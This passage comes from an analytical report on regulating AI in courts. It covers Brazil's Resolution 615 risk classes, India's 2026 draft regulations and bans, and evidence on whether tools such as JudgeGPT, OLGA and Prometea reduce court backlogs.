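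The line between HR4 and LR4 is especially important for tools that draft rulings. Suppose the judge in the hotel dispute decides to award €60,000 and tells the software to write up the reasons. The Brazilian rules would class this use as low-risk, because the judge has made the decision and the software is following instructions. If the software reads the file and proposes €60,000 itself, it is quantifying damages, which is high-risk. The same program can do both, so its risk class may depend on the judge's instructions.

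The risk class also determines which software a judge may use. Judges may use public chatbots, preferably through their court. If the court offers no suitable system, they may take out a private subscription, provided they have had training and inform the court. They may not use private or external systems for high-risk tasks, and may give them confidential files only if the data are anonymised or technically protected. A judge could therefore ask a commercial chatbot to summarise a public file, but not to decide who should win.

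Ferrari (2025), in *Brazilian Choices in Regulating Generative AI*, counts this combination of court-built systems and regulated private subscriptions among the main choices in the resolution. The combination brings into the open the kind of unofficial use that the UNESCO survey of justice workers found. But a court would struggle to detect a judge who asked a private chatbot for a verdict. It is also unclear how the ban on external systems applies when a court builds its own tool on a technology company's model.

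### Software that detects deviations

Items LR2 and LR3 cover the software most likely to pressure judges to conform. Under LR2, courts may use AI to detect patterns in decisions and departures from them, as long as the software doesn't replace human evaluation and serves the CNJ's stated aims of "internal court support and the standardization of case law". LR3 covers analytics that help judges make decisions, but this software may not make moral judgments about evidence or about people's profiles and conduct.

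There is a reasonable case for the low-risk classification. Brazilian law makes some precedents binding, including the Supreme Federal Court's rulings on questions of general repercussion. A judge who overlooks one has probably made a legal error, which an appeal would correct at the parties' expense. Software that points out the precedent before the judge signs saves time. It also doesn't reduce the judge's freedom, because the law already requires the judge to apply the precedent or explain why it doesn't fit.

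A pattern in colleagues' rulings has no such authority, yet LR2 lists the two together. Suppose a passenger sues an airline over a cancelled flight. Judges at the court usually award about 5,000 reais in such cases, but this judge drafts an award of 9,000 because the passenger missed a parent's funeral. No binding precedent fixes the amount. An alert would show only that the award is unusual, and the facts might justify an unusual award.

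As in China, the pressure on the judge depends on who sees the alert. "Internal court support" is broad enough to cover sending an alert only to the judge, giving the court president a monthly list of flagged rulings, and using that list to decide promotions. LR2 puts all three in the same class.

Articles 32 and 34 give judges some protection from the software. It may not bind its users or limit their final authority, and the judge must be able to change anything it produces. Resolution 615 also does not require judges to explain to their superiors why they departed from the software's output, a practice that Luo describes in China. However, these safeguards do little to protect a judge from a superior who acts on that output.

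A judge who objected to such monitoring could argue that it falls under HR1. Software that shows how often one judge departs from colleagues identifies a pattern in a person's behaviour, which HR1 classifies as high-risk. A court could reply that LR2 should take priority because it deals specifically with decision patterns. The judge might lose even if HR1 applied, because HR1 has an exception for situations of "minimal or controlled risk".

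The low-risk class fits software that shows a judge a binding precedent, and perhaps software that privately compares the judge's rulings with those of colleagues. It is a poor fit for software that reports individual judges' deviations to people with power over their careers. The European Commission's draft guidelines are stricter and treat even software that analyses a case and selects precedents for it as high-risk. To deal with the pressure on judges, the CNJ would only need to make deviation software high-risk when someone other than the judge can see results that name the judge.

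Under the resolution, a National Committee on AI in the Judiciary can reclassify a tool on its own initiative or after a reasoned request, and it must review the high-risk list at least once a year. Only judges and CNJ officials can vote on the committee. Some of these judges are chosen from nominees of judges' professional associations, and they may well care about being monitored. Lawyers, prosecutors, public defenders and civil society have seats and can speak but not vote.

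### Registration, audits and disclosure

Every AI system that a court uses or develops must appear in Sinapses, a national platform where courts can also store, train, test and share their models. A court must register a high-risk system before development begins and a low-risk one before putting it into use. The CNJ must publish a list of the systems, with a plain description and the risk class of each.

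The CNJ began this work before the new resolution. Since 2021, it has collected data on courts' AI projects and published them on open dashboards (Suriani and Pacheco, 2025). *Continuities and disruptions in the National Council of Justice's strategy* describes the CNJ's plan to gather the courts' separate models on one cloud platform, where any participating court could adapt them. Sharing models avoids paying for the same tool many times, but one flawed model could then affect many courts at once.

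The court that develops or buys a system also decides its risk class, which gives it a reason to choose the lower one. The committee can correct the class and order audits, though the resolution does not guarantee auditors unrestricted access to the source code. The bar association, prosecutors and public defenders can see audit reports and ask the committee to investigate. But Portulans Institute's *Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian Courts* (2025) warns that civil society faces obstacles in supervising the tools.

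When an incident harms the system's operation, data security or the service to the public, the court must tell the committee within 72 hours of identifying the problem, and explain its causes and the corrections made. A data leak clearly qualifies. A summary that omits a key document might also qualify, but the court can report it only if someone notices the omission, and automation bias makes that less likely.

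Litigants may never learn that AI helped write a ruling. A judge who used generative AI this way may mention it in the text but does not have to. The court's internal system must record the use automatically, for statistics and possible audits, but the resolution gives the airline passenger in the earlier example no express right to know whether software drafted the award. Courts must also tell the public about the AI in their services, but only in general terms that don't help someone who wants to challenge a particular decision.

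The Council may have made disclosure optional for fear that parties would appeal simply because a judge had used AI. With 40.9 million new cases a year, even a small rise in the share appealed would add a lot of work for the courts. But when judges don't disclose their use of AI, it is harder to find cases in which a judge signed a bad draft without reading it. A short standard notice stating what the software did, such as summarising the file, would give the parties something specific to check.

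Resolution 615 has no penalties of its own for courts or judges who break it. The committee monitors compliance "without a disciplinary nature", in the English version, but it can set a deadline for correcting a fault and refer the matter to the competent authority. A court that puts a high-risk tool in the low-risk class therefore mainly risks an instruction to correct the classification. Judges remain fully responsible for their rulings, so ordinary disciplinary rules could still apply to them. Contracts with technology companies must provide for termination and penalties if a company disobeys Brazilian law or court decisions.

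### Closing cases faster and opening them faster

The news site Rest of World has reported that AI is helping Brazilian judges close cases quickly, but is also helping lawyers open new ones quickly. A lawyer who once needed an afternoon to draft a consumer claim can now draft many similar ones in that time, and each needs an answer from the defendant and a decision from the court. The extra cases could therefore take up the time that AI saves the courts.

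National figures are consistent with this account but don't prove it. New cases rose by 1.4 million in 2025, or about 3.5%, only slightly faster than the average of about 3% a year implied by the 61% increase over 16 years. Filings were also rising long before lawyers had chatbots. Comparing growth in claims that are easy to draft with AI with growth in claims that are not would better show how much AI has added.

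The CNJ responded on 30 June 2026 by launching another AI system, Atalaia, which looks for artificial claims, abusive conduct and mass litigation across the country. Brasil 247's *Fachin defende uso de IA no Judiciário* (2026) reports that Edson Fachin, who heads both the CNJ and the Supreme Federal Court, defended the system as a way to help courts identify abuse without replacing judges.

Atalaia could save courts from deciding thousands of invented claims, but it may also flag valid claims about a widespread wrong as abuse. If a bank charges 10,000 customers an illegal fee and one law firm represents them all, the claims will look almost identical because the bank treated the customers identically. Software that identifies the behaviour patterns of individual lawyers or claimants would normally be high-risk under HR1. If a court used those patterns to rank people and decide whose claim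 to believe, it could break the third ban in Article 10.

### Private analytics and the national AI bill

Resolution 615 applies to AI within the judiciary. It mentions outsiders mainly as people who interact with the courts' systems, and it has no rule on private judge analytics. If a company sells the same program to a court and a law firm, only the court has to register it. The firm could use it to rank judges by the damages they award in airline cases, which could lead to prosecution in France.

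Other laws limit what the firm can do with the results. As in the EU, the firm needs a legal basis under data protection law to process judges' names. The Code of Civil Procedure also requires courts to assign cases at random among judges who share the same work. A plaintiff who drops a claim and refiles it normally goes back to the first judge, which prevents plaintiffs from refiling to get a different one. As in the United States, lawyers can still choose between courts where the law allows it.

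Congress could still change the rules for courts. The Senate passed a general AI bill, Bill 2338/2023, in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice describes Brazil as still seeking to establish a general framework. Under the Senate's version, AI that helps judges investigate facts and apply the law is high-risk if it endangers individual freedoms or the democratic rule of law. A statute would override the CNJ's annex where the two conflicted, so heavier duties could apply to some tools that courts now register as low-risk.

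## India: court pilots and the Supreme Court's draft regulations

In June 2026 India's Supreme Court published draft rules that would bar courts from using AI to predict how a dispute will end or to score the people involved in it. For most other court work, the draft's default is that courts should adopt AI. Lawyers and companies would remain free to study how named judges decide.

### Where the backlog sits

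India had 56.4 million pending cases in July 2026, according to official figures reported in Pandey's *Over 96,000 Cases Pending In Supreme Court* (2026). The district and lower courts held 49.8 million, or about 88%. Thyagarajan's *26 cases pending in Supreme Court for 30+ years* reports that the 25 high courts, which head the states' court systems, held 6.4 million and the Supreme Court about 96,000.

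The high courts had almost as many cases over 30 years old as the district courts (about 81,000 each), although their total caseload is only an eighth as large. Two-thirds of the high courts' cases of that age were in the Allahabad High Court.

By November more than 58 million cases were pending across India and more than 7,300 posts in the district judiciary were vacant, according to *7,300 district judiciary posts vacant, 5.8 crore cases pending across India* (Mohanty, 2026). S. R. Singh, a retired high court judge, told Mohanty that officials start looking for a replacement only after a judge retires, and can take up to three years to appoint one.

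*The Digital Transformation of the Indian Judiciary* (2026), from the government's Press Information Bureau, states that courts have consistently decided more cases each year than people file. That is hard to reconcile with a growing total of pending cases. Part of the explanation may be that courts add old paper files to the national count as they digitise them.

### What the pilots do

The best-known AI tools were designed for the Supreme Court, which holds less than 0.2% of the pending cases. The Press Information Bureau's *From Digitisation to Intelligence* (2026) described their status in February:

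| Tool | What it does | Status in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SUPACE | Finds precedents and helps judges understand the facts of a case | Experimental, not in regular use |
| LegRAA | Analyses documents, extracts legal references and organises research | Supports judges as a research aid; extent of use not given |
| SUVAS | Translates Supreme Court judgments into Indian languages | In use for 18 languages |
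| Speech recognition | Transcribes oral arguments | In use for major constitutional cases, with gradual extension to other hearings |
| Defect checker | Flags mistakes in electronic filings | Pilot with a limited group of lawyers |

People often describe SUPACE as further along than it is. In March 2025 the Ministry of Law and Justice told parliament, in *Use of AI in Supreme Court Case Management*, that SUPACE was experimental and that the court might deploy it after buying specialised processors. Eleven months later it was still experimental, although the press office's summary named it among the tools "supporting courts". A lawyers' association has since listed it among the systems the Supreme Court already uses.

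SUPACE would also be the most sensitive of these tools if judges used it regularly. It would be high-risk under the European Commission's draft guidelines.

Transcription tools have spread to lower courts. The Week's *Supreme Court extends consultation on AI rules for courts* (2026) lists the transcription tool Adalat among those that courts have adopted ad hoc, but the Kerala High Court told the state's trial courts to use Adalat AI to record witness testimony, starting in November 2025. A transcription error could be serious because a judge on appeal may know a witness only through the transcript.

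The government's two accounts of these tools give no error rates and no measured time savings. They describe people checking the transcripts and translations, but not how many mistakes they find. A useful test of transcription would compare a sample of transcripts with the recordings, separately for each language and type of hearing, because an overall average could hide poor results for witnesses who speak a less common dialect.

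The budget for new technology is small. The current phase of the national e-Courts project has a budget of 72.1 billion rupees. According to The Week, 536 million of that, 0.7% of the total, is allocated to future technology, which includes AI.

### From invented precedents to national rules

The Kerala High Court issued a policy on AI for its district courts in July 2025. The policy forbids judges from using AI to reach findings, orders or judgments and requires courts to record each use of AI. Violations may lead to disciplinary action. The Gujarat High Court issued its own policy in 2026.

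Meanwhile, AI-invented precedents had begun to appear in rulings. In *Gummadi Usha Rani v. Sure Mallikarjuna Rao*, a trial court relied on such precedents, according to Chambers and Partners' *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts*. In February 2026 the Supreme Court treated this as misconduct, not merely a legal error. In another case that year, *Pooja Ramesh Singh v. Jammu & Kashmir Bank*, it held that a decision based on fake, AI-generated material is "no decision at all".

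The Supreme Court's AI committee published its draft on 3 June. The Pioneer's *SC releases draft regulations on use of AI in courts* (2026) links the need for rules to these invented cases, while Supreme Court Observer's *Order in the Digital Court* presents the draft as a continuation of the court's push to adopt AI. The draft's text supports both explanations. The committee allowed 17 days for comments, then extended the deadline to 15 July after requests for more time, according to the Supreme Court of India's *Extension of time for submission of views/comments* (2026).

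### The presumption in favour of AI

Regulation 16 of the Supreme Court of India's *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts, 2026* (2026) directs every court to look for AI tools that demonstrably improve access to justice, reduce delays or make administration more efficient. It sets a presumption in favour of responsible adoption "unless proved otherwise". Anyone who refuses or restricts a tool must give written reasons, and the restriction must go no further than the problem requires.

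The Alternative Law Forum, an Indian legal rights group, wants the court to delete this regulation. Its *Response Paper to the Supreme Court of India’s Draft Regulations*, by Mrudula V and Harikrishnan R, argues that the presumption reverses the usual burden of proof for a risky technology, without a study showing that AI improves rulings. The group proposes first surveying how judges already use AI, then running pilots in a few courts and publishing an independent assessment.

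The Supreme Court Advocates-on-Record Association (SCAORA), which represents the lawyers entitled to file cases at the Court, also wants AI introduced more slowly. It wants AI kept out of functions that directly affect litigants' rights until safeguards exist, and current tools audited before the new framework begins, according to Bar and Bench's *SCAORA seeks removal of mandatory AI disclosure requirement for lawyers*. The draft would instead give courts a year after the rules take effect to review tools already in use.

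The draft contains some checks on careless adoption. Before approving a tool, the responsible authority must see an assessment of its training data, its risks of bias and error, and its security. But testing in a controlled environment is optional, and the bodies that assess the tools also have a duty to promote them. Audits must be in-house, and courts may not share source code or data with an outside auditor. Mrudula V and Harikrishnan R doubt that court staff will have the skills to examine complex commercial systems. They also fear that courts will come to depend on private vendors, possibly foreign ones, and would prefer public institutions to build the tools.

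Mrudula V and Harikrishnan R, however, overstate Regulation 16 when they read it as ordering individual officers to use AI. The duty to give reasons applies to refusing to *permit* a tool, and Regulation 40 lets the officer supervising a system reject anything it produces.

There is also a good case for encouraging adoption. A litigant who reads only Tamil cannot follow an English judgment until someone translates it, so refusing a decent translation tool can also harm litigants. According to TaxGuru, the Chartered Accountants Association in Surat endorsed the draft's innovation-friendly approach but asked for independent, confidential audits. In its *Comments on the draft ‘Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence’* (2026), the digital rights group SFLC.in welcomed a comprehensive framework but found the protection of sensitive court data inadequate.

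A narrower presumption would address much of the criticism. It could cover tasks such as translation and transcription, where a person can check the output against the original, and require supporters of other tools to prove the tools' value first.

### Which predictions the draft bans

Regulation 16 itself prohibits using tools that assist court processes for "dispute-outcome prediction". This matches the law ministry's 2025 statement that the Supreme Court was neither using nor considering a prediction system. A Chinese-style program that estimates the usual sentence for a theft would therefore probably be unlawful in an Indian court.

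Regulation 20 lists further bans, which the draft calls absolute. The most important for this subject are:

- **Risk scoring** for any purpose, including decisions on bail, the risk of reoffending and the credibility of witnesses.
- **Predicting or profiling the future conduct** of parties, accused persons, witnesses or lawyers.
- **Surveillance or continuous monitoring** of judges, lawyers, litigants and others, unless a law specifically authorises it.
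- **Opaque or undisclosed AI** in any process that may materially affect someone's rights or liberty.
- **Reaching a judicial outcome** through AI alone.

The ban on risk scoring is wider than Brazil's, which covers predictions of crime used in the reasons for a ruling. An Indian judge could not use a reoffending score even as background.

Regulation 20 of the draft forbids courts from using AI to reach outcomes such as judgments and sentences only when they rely on AI alone. The draft allows AI output on sentencing questions as advice, provided that a judge evaluates the matter independently. The Pioneer overstates the ban when it reports that Regulation 20 strictly forbids using AI to reach such outcomes. Mrudula V and Harikrishnan R list "predictive adjudication" among the Regulation 20 bans, but the term does not appear there.

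In the hotel dispute, the court's software drafted an award of €60,000. Under the Indian draft regulations, that figure could be either permitted advice or a forbidden prediction of the outcome. The regulations do not define outcome prediction, so a vendor could avoid the ban by calling the figure a recommendation, although its effect on a busy judge would be the same. According to LiveLaw, SCAORA warns that judges and staff with heavy workloads may increasingly defer to such outputs.

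SCAORA also sees a contradiction in the draft, which demands explainability although one regulation allows opaque systems under "heightened scrutiny". Regulation 20 resolves part of this by banning opaque tools wherever rights are at stake. But the definition of explainability is weak, because a system only has to be able to give a layperson a comprehensible account of how it reached its answer. A large language model can nearly always write such an account, but the Strasbourg free-speech experiment showed that a thorough explanation is little evidence of a correct answer.

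### Whether courts may compare named judges

Regulation 19 permits "court performance assessment" with AI, subject to written approval. The draft does not specify whether the assessment may name judges, and its other provisions support different answers.

The ban on profiling does not protect judges, because it covers only parties, accused persons, witnesses and lawyers. The ban on monitoring mentions judicial officers, but it applies only to surveillance or continuous monitoring. A dashboard that updated each judge's reversals and adjournments daily would probably violate it, but a yearly table of the same figures might not, even though it could affect a judge's career just as much.

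Restricting the assessment to courts would not solve the problem, because most Indian trial courts have a single judge. A table comparing the courts in a district would in effect compare their judges.

A high court could also rely on the exception for monitoring that a law authorises. Article 235 of the Constitution gives high courts control over the district courts, including postings and promotions. A judge could reply that the draft requires the law to authorise AI monitoring "specifically", which this general power does not do. The judge could also cite the last ban in Regulation 20, which covers any use of AI that may compromise the independence of judicial decision-making. That ban is broad enough to cover comparisons of how judges rule, but probably not a count of how many cases they close.

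The Indian draft also neither lists the software behind deviation alerts nor bans it by name, whereas Brazil expressly permits it. An alert that went only to the judge might qualify as help with legal research. An alert that sent an unfinished ruling to a superior would risk breaching the ban on compromising the confidentiality of judicial deliberations.

The Supreme Court could settle most of this by adding judges to the list of people whom courts may not profile, with an exception for figures that only the judge they describe can see.

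### Analytics outside the courts

The draft regulations leave private judge analytics almost untouched. They apply to AI in the judicial and administrative functions of courts and tribunals, so a law firm could buy or build a tool that ranks judges by how often they grant bail. A company could also publish a ranking of lawyers, because the ban on profiling them applies only within court processes.

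The draft could still affect such tools in two ways. First, a company that supplies AI to a court may not use court data for any purpose outside its contract. The draft defines court data as anything a court generates, which read literally includes published judgments. A vendor that also sold judge analytics might therefore need to keep the two businesses separate, while a competitor with no court contracts could use the same judgments freely.

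The second is disclosure. Parties must declare when they have used AI to prepare a document, pleading or piece of evidence, and the court can then ask which system they used and how. A lawyer who used analytics only to choose a court would have nothing to declare, but one who used them to shape a written argument might, and the judge could then learn that the lawyer had studied the judge's record. SCAORA wants to drop this duty, partly because a declaration might influence the judge. It would instead have lawyers certify that they have personally checked every authority they cite.

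Other Indian law may restrain companies more than the draft does. "Scandalising" a court is criminal contempt in India, so a company that published figures as proof of a judge's bias would face a legal risk that an American company would not.

### What follows a breach

If a court breaks one of the Regulation 20 bans, someone must report it to the AI secretariat, the administrative office attached to each court's AI committee. The committee, which consists mainly of judges, then investigates and can suspend the system or order other remedies. A party harmed by the prohibited use can also apply to the court that used the system, which may make any order it thinks fit.

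The draft does not specify whether the party gets a new hearing or whether a judge who knowingly broke the rules faces discipline. Mrudula V and Harikrishnan R argue that this leaves too much to discretion and makes the law unpredictable. The Supreme Court has been clearer in its own rulings, which hold that a judgment that is "no decision at all" cannot stand.

These remedies apply only to breaches of Regulation 20. The ban on outcome prediction is in Regulation 16, so breaking it does not trigger them unless the same conduct also breaks a Regulation 20 ban. The same is true of using an unapproved tool or failing to tell the parties about AI. The parties could still appeal or use other legal remedies, and high courts may create wider complaint procedures. Moving the prediction ban into Regulation 20 would close the most obvious gap.

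Also, only parties have the right to apply. If a high court unlawfully monitored a district judge, the judge could report the breach, but the report would go to a committee of the same court, which also controls the judge's career.

Litigants would at least be more likely to discover a problem than in Brazil, because the draft regulations would require courts to tell the parties when an AI tool materially assists with case management, document analysis or administration in a way that may affect their case. This duty also covers tasks that seem minor. SCAORA points out that software that decides which cases are urgent can seriously affect people's rights. If it ranks a bail application too low, for example, someone can stay in jail longer.

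The draft requires people to check what the software produces, but an officer may skip the check after recording reasons, and the AI secretariat can exempt classes of administrative tools that it considers reliable. Mrudula V and Harikrishnan R want the regulations to limit the acceptable reasons for skipping the check.

### Whether the rules can bind the high courts

SCAORA questions whether the Supreme Court can impose these rules nationally. According to LiveLaw, SCAORA argues that Article 145 of the Constitution lets the court regulate its own practice but not that of the high courts, which have independent powers to make rules. The draft does not name its legal basis.

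The draft partly avoids the problem by letting each high court's chief justice choose when the rules take effect in the courts below, with different dates for different provisions. That respects the high courts' independence, but it sets no deadline. A chief justice could delay the bans for years, and 88% of pending cases are in courts where the start date depends on a chief justice's decision.

High courts could also add their own directions, as long as these met the national minimum standards. Kerala could therefore probably keep its stricter ban on using AI to reach findings, though Regulation 16 might require it to justify the restriction in writing.

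The rules were still a draft when the Hindi newspaper Jagran reported on AI in Indian courts on 24 November 2026, more than four months after the consultation closed.

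## Does AI reduce court backlogs?

AI can speed up parts of a court's work, and in a large trial in Pakistan, courts decided more cases when more of their judges had an AI assistant. But a backlog shrinks only if a court decides more cases than it receives, and AI also makes cases easier to file. There is still no good evidence that AI by itself has cleared a court's backlog.

### The case for faster courts

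Delay can deny justice even to people who eventually win. A worker who waits three years for unpaid wages may lose their home, and an employer with a weak defence can use the wait to push for a cheap settlement. Appointing more judges is slow and expensive. Pakistan has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union, according to Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*.

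Overloaded courts also make mistakes. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County handles up to 30,000 requests a year for default judgments in debt cases, in which the creditor can win because the debtor has not responded. Court lawyers spend about four minutes on each request. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 of these judgments and concluded that the court should have refused 4% outright and awarded less in 10%. The alternative to using AI in a court like this is a hurried human check.

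Many cases are also alike, so a small saving can repeat thousands of times. AI might help in four ways:

- It can do clerical work, such as sorting files and copying details into forms.
- It can help judges research the law and draft rulings.
- It can group similar claims so that judges handle them together.
- It can encourage earlier settlements by showing both sides the same forecast.

Clerical automation is easiest for undisputed claims, such as those in Estonia's payment order procedure, but these need little of a judge's time anyway.

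### How a backlog responds

Suppose a court has 200,000 pending cases, receives 100,000 a year and decides 95,000. Its backlog grows by 5,000 a year. If AI raises output by 10%, the court decides 104,500 cases a year and the backlog falls by 4,500 a year, so clearing it takes about 44 years. If filings also rise by 5%, the backlog still grows by 500 a year.

| Change in output | Change in filings | Clearance rate | Yearly change in backlog | Time to clear it |
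|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 95% | +5,000 | Never |
| +6.3% | None | 101% | −985 | About 200 years |
| +10% | None | 104.5% | −4,500 | About 44 years |
| +10% | +5% | 99.5% | +500 | Never |
| +26% | None | 119.7% | −19,700 | About 10 years |

Every case takes some time, so a court doesn't need to eliminate its backlog. But even reducing it to one year's work would take about 21 years with a 10% rise in output.

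To decide 10% more cases by saving time on a single task, a judge would have to cut the time it takes by much more than 10%. The judges in the Pakistani trial spent about 16 hours a week on legal research and writing. In a 45-hour week, cutting that time by a quarter would free four hours, enough to decide about 10% more cases if judges spent all of it on other cases. Hearings and waits for witnesses and expert reports would take as long as before.

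### Two controlled studies

In the Pakistani trial, researchers built JudgeGPT, a chatbot that uses OpenAI's GPT-4 models and searches Pakistani rulings and statutes. They randomly divided 1,559 trial judges into three groups. One group of 1,197 received the chatbot and training in how to use it. Another 180 received the chatbot and a general course on technology and law, and 182 received only the general course.

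The court records were broken down only by district, so Mehmood and colleagues compared districts that had more judges in the first group with districts that had fewer. They estimate that the median level of exposure led a district to resolve 1,848 more cases a year, or 6.3% of the average. Appeals fell slightly. They put the return at $10 or more for every dollar spent, but this counts as savings the salaries of extra judges whom Pakistan might never have hired.

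The district comparison is weaker evidence than the random assignment suggests. About three-quarters of the participants received both the chatbot and the training, so a district's exposure depended heavily on how many of its judges had enrolled, and enrollment was not random. The districts looked similar beforehand on the measured characteristics, but keen judges may still have been more common in courts that were already improving. The researchers also designed the tool they tested.

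Judges trained to use JudgeGPT used it four times as much as those who took the general course. They also used it more for improving and summarising text and less for open legal questions, whose answers take longer to check. A court that buys software without training its judges will therefore probably gain less.

The trial measured cases resolved, not the size of the backlog. In the example court, a 6.3% rise in output would reduce the backlog by only about 1,000 cases a year. A court where every judge used the tool might gain more.

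Worledge and colleagues tested a tool for the Los Angeles debt cases. It checks each file against seven legal requirements and quotes the passages that support its answers. They randomly assigned 66 law students to review cases with or without it. Students with the tool spent 25.9% less time on each requirement and were 6.0% more accurate.

The students were new to the work and had up to ten minutes per case, so court staff might gain more or less than they did. If staff also saved 26% of the four minutes they spend on each request, the court would save about 520 hours a year on 30,000 requests, less than a third of one full-time job. Better checking can also create work, because each corrected claim needs another review. In the audit, 32% of the judgments contained errors that the creditor should have corrected first.

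### Similar claims in Germany

Germany's diesel cases show how grouping works. Thousands of car owners sued manufacturers such as Volkswagen and Mercedes over software that allegedly reduced emissions only during official tests. In 2023 the Higher Regional Court in Stuttgart had more than 13,000 appeals from these cases pending. Law firms wrote them from templates, and the documents often ran to more than 180 pages.

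The court launched OLGA, an assistant developed with IBM, in 2022. It finds the facts that distinguish one appeal from another, such as the engine type and whether the manufacturer recalled the car, and sorts the appeals into groups the judges have defined. Judges can then schedule similar cases with the same lawyers on a single day, or have OLGA insert the price and mileage into a standard ruling. They can check each fact where it appears in the file.

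*Artificial intelligence in proceedings relating to the so-called ‘Dieselgate’ scandal* (Spoenle, 2026) reports that the court received more than 28,000 diesel appeals and had fewer than 5,000 left in autumn 2025. Spoenle, who worked on the project, attributes some of the fall to OLGA. But this is a before-and-after figure with no comparison court, and two other changes could explain much of the fall.

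First, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled in June 2023 that buyers could claim between 5% and 15% of the purchase price even if the manufacturer had not acted intentionally. Until higher courts settled the law, the Stuttgart judges could not make full use of OLGA's standard rulings. Second, diesel litigation dwindled so much in 2025 that lower courts no longer felt much pressure to get a similar tool. A wave of claims about one product eventually ends, unlike the steady flow of new cases in the example court.

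The state's justice ministry had already called OLGA a success in 2023. Its answer to parliament, in Landtag von Baden-Württemberg's *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Justiz* (2023), relied on judges' impressions and their estimate that clearing the files without OLGA would take many years, but gave no measured saving.

According to a document from the state parliament of North Rhine-Westphalia, Frauke, a program tested in Frankfurt, analyses the parties' briefs in air passengers' claims, extracts key data and suggests passages for the judgment. The document also reports about 37,300 cases at the local court in Cologne, which handles claims against Lufthansa. These claims are suited to grouping because many passengers on one delayed flight have nearly the same case. But there is no well-documented measurement of the time Frauke saves.

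Brandenburg has spent about €140,000 on KAI, its own tool for air passenger claims. The Brandenburg Ministry of Justice's *KI entlastet die Brandenburger Justiz* presents greater efficiency as a prospect, not a result. Germany's justice ministers noted in the Justizministerkonferenz's *Effizientere Bearbeitung von Fluggastrechteklagen bei Gericht durch den Einsatz von digitalen Systemen* (2021) that both passengers and airlines were also using specialised legal software.

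### Prometea's claimed savings

The public prosecutor's office in Buenos Aires began developing Prometea in 2017 to draft legal opinions. The program compares a new case with earlier ones, proposes the solution used in the closest matches and writes the document for a person to check. Corvalán (2020), who co-created the program, reports in *Prometea* that preparing 1,000 opinions on housing rights took 45 days instead of 174. UNESCO Chair's *PROMETEA*, which summarises a report by the Inter-American Development Bank, adds that requests to send a case to trial took 38 days instead of 167.

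These figures compare Prometea with the earlier manual pace, so they cannot separate the software's effect from other changes in how the office worked. They also cover only the prosecutor's opinion. A judge still has to decide the case afterward, so faster opinions may simply move the queue to the judge.

Corvalán also reports a 96% success rate for Prometea's predictions. A separate test on traffic accidents shows why such a figure should be compared with a base rate. Prometea had to predict whether something had broken the causal link between the accident and the damage. It correctly referred two of the 18 files to a human because they weren't traffic cases, and it was right about 15 of the other 16. In all 15, the correct answer was that the link was unbroken, so a program that always gave this answer would also have been right about at least 15 of the 16.

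### When a forecast helps the parties settle

Two sides usually go to trial because they disagree about who will win. In a simplified version of the hotel dispute, the joiner wins either the full €80,000 or nothing, and each side pays €12,000 for its own lawyers. The joiner estimates a 75% chance of winning, so a trial is worth €60,000 on average, or €48,000 after legal fees. The hotel puts the joiner's chance at only 30%, so it expects a trial to cost €24,000 on average, plus €12,000 in fees. The hotel will therefore pay at most €36,000 to settle, but the joiner will not accept less than €48,000.

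If both sides see and trust a forecast of 65%, the joiner will accept €40,000 or more and the hotel will pay up to €64,000. Any figure between the two leaves both better off than a trial. In general, a settlement is possible if the gap between the two sides' estimates, multiplied by the amount at stake, is no larger than their combined costs. Here, they can settle if the gap is 30 percentage points or less.

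If only the joiner has the tool, the joiner's minimum falls to €40,000, but the hotel still offers at most €36,000, so they don't settle. The tool can also prevent a settlement that would otherwise have happened. A joiner who expected a 40% chance of winning would have accepted €20,000, but will refuse the hotel's €36,000 after seeing the 65% forecast. The joiner could show the hotel the forecast, but the hotel has good reason to distrust a number its opponent has chosen to reveal.

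AI can also discourage settlement by making lawsuits cheaper. If it halves each side's costs to €6,000, the parties can settle only if their estimates differ by 15 points or less. Many lawsuits settle eventually anyway, so settling them earlier saves the court only the work it would have done in between.

A court can solve the problem of unequal access by giving both sides the same estimate. OLGA can calculate the likely damages in a diesel case. According to Spoenle, the judges can then send the figure to both parties and invite them to settle before setting a hearing date. An estimate from the court that will decide the case is more credible than one from a vendor. It is also harder to refuse, which could push a party with unusual facts into a poor settlement.

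### More cases coming in

In the United States, the number of people suing without a lawyer has risen sharply since chatbots became widely available. Shah and Levy's *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (2026) found that federal civil cases with a self-represented party, excluding those brought by prisoners, rose from an average of 23,210 a year between 2005 and 2022 to 41,490 in 2025. Their share of all cases rose from about 11% to 16.8%. *The New Pro Se* found a similar rise among plaintiffs, from 11.3% to 16.9%, which persisted after adjusting for earlier trends.

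Each of these cases also produces more work. By mid-2025, the average self-represented case generated 23.3 filings, orders and other docket entries in its first 180 days, up from 16.9 before the chatbots. The time courts took to resolve such cases hardly changed.

The increase occurred mainly in simpler cases, such as civil rights and consumer credit claims, where a chatbot can do much of the initial drafting, but Shah and Levy don't claim to have proved that AI caused it. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* points out that people in financial trouble also bring such cases and often can't afford a lawyer. It adds that the federal government cut back its enforcement of consumer and civil rights law in 2025, leaving more people to sue for themselves. AI probably contributed to the increase, but nobody has established how much.

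Australia's workplace tribunal, the Fair Work Commission, has had a similar increase in cases. It received 44,039 in the ten months to April 2026, almost as many as in the whole previous year, according to its *General Manager statement* (2026), which names AI as one cause among several. *Drowning in dismissal claims* (Shannon and Rothfield, 2026) reports early research for the tribunal suggesting that 40% to 50% of applicants in dismissal and related cases use AI, though many of them might have applied anyway. The tribunal's president said weak cases had become harder to identify and dispose of quickly, according to iTnews' *Fair Work Commission bogged down by AI filings*.

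More filings can also mean better access to justice. If a chatbot helps a tenant bring a valid claim they would otherwise have dropped, the backlog grows by one case but the tenant is better off. Courts in Brazil face the same combination of faster decisions and rising filings.

### What a good evaluation would measure

An evaluation should report filings and decisions separately as well as the clearance rate, because the rate can rise when fewer people sue. Shenzhen publicises cases per judge, which is an even weaker measure of the backlog.

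Time to decision is easy to misread because the recently filed cases that have already ended are the quick ones. Suppose half of a court's cases take six months and half take 18. A year after the court adopts a tool, only the six-month cases filed since then have ended, so the average seems to have fallen from 12 months to six. Shah and Levy avoid this mistake by comparing the share of cases that end within 180 days of filing.

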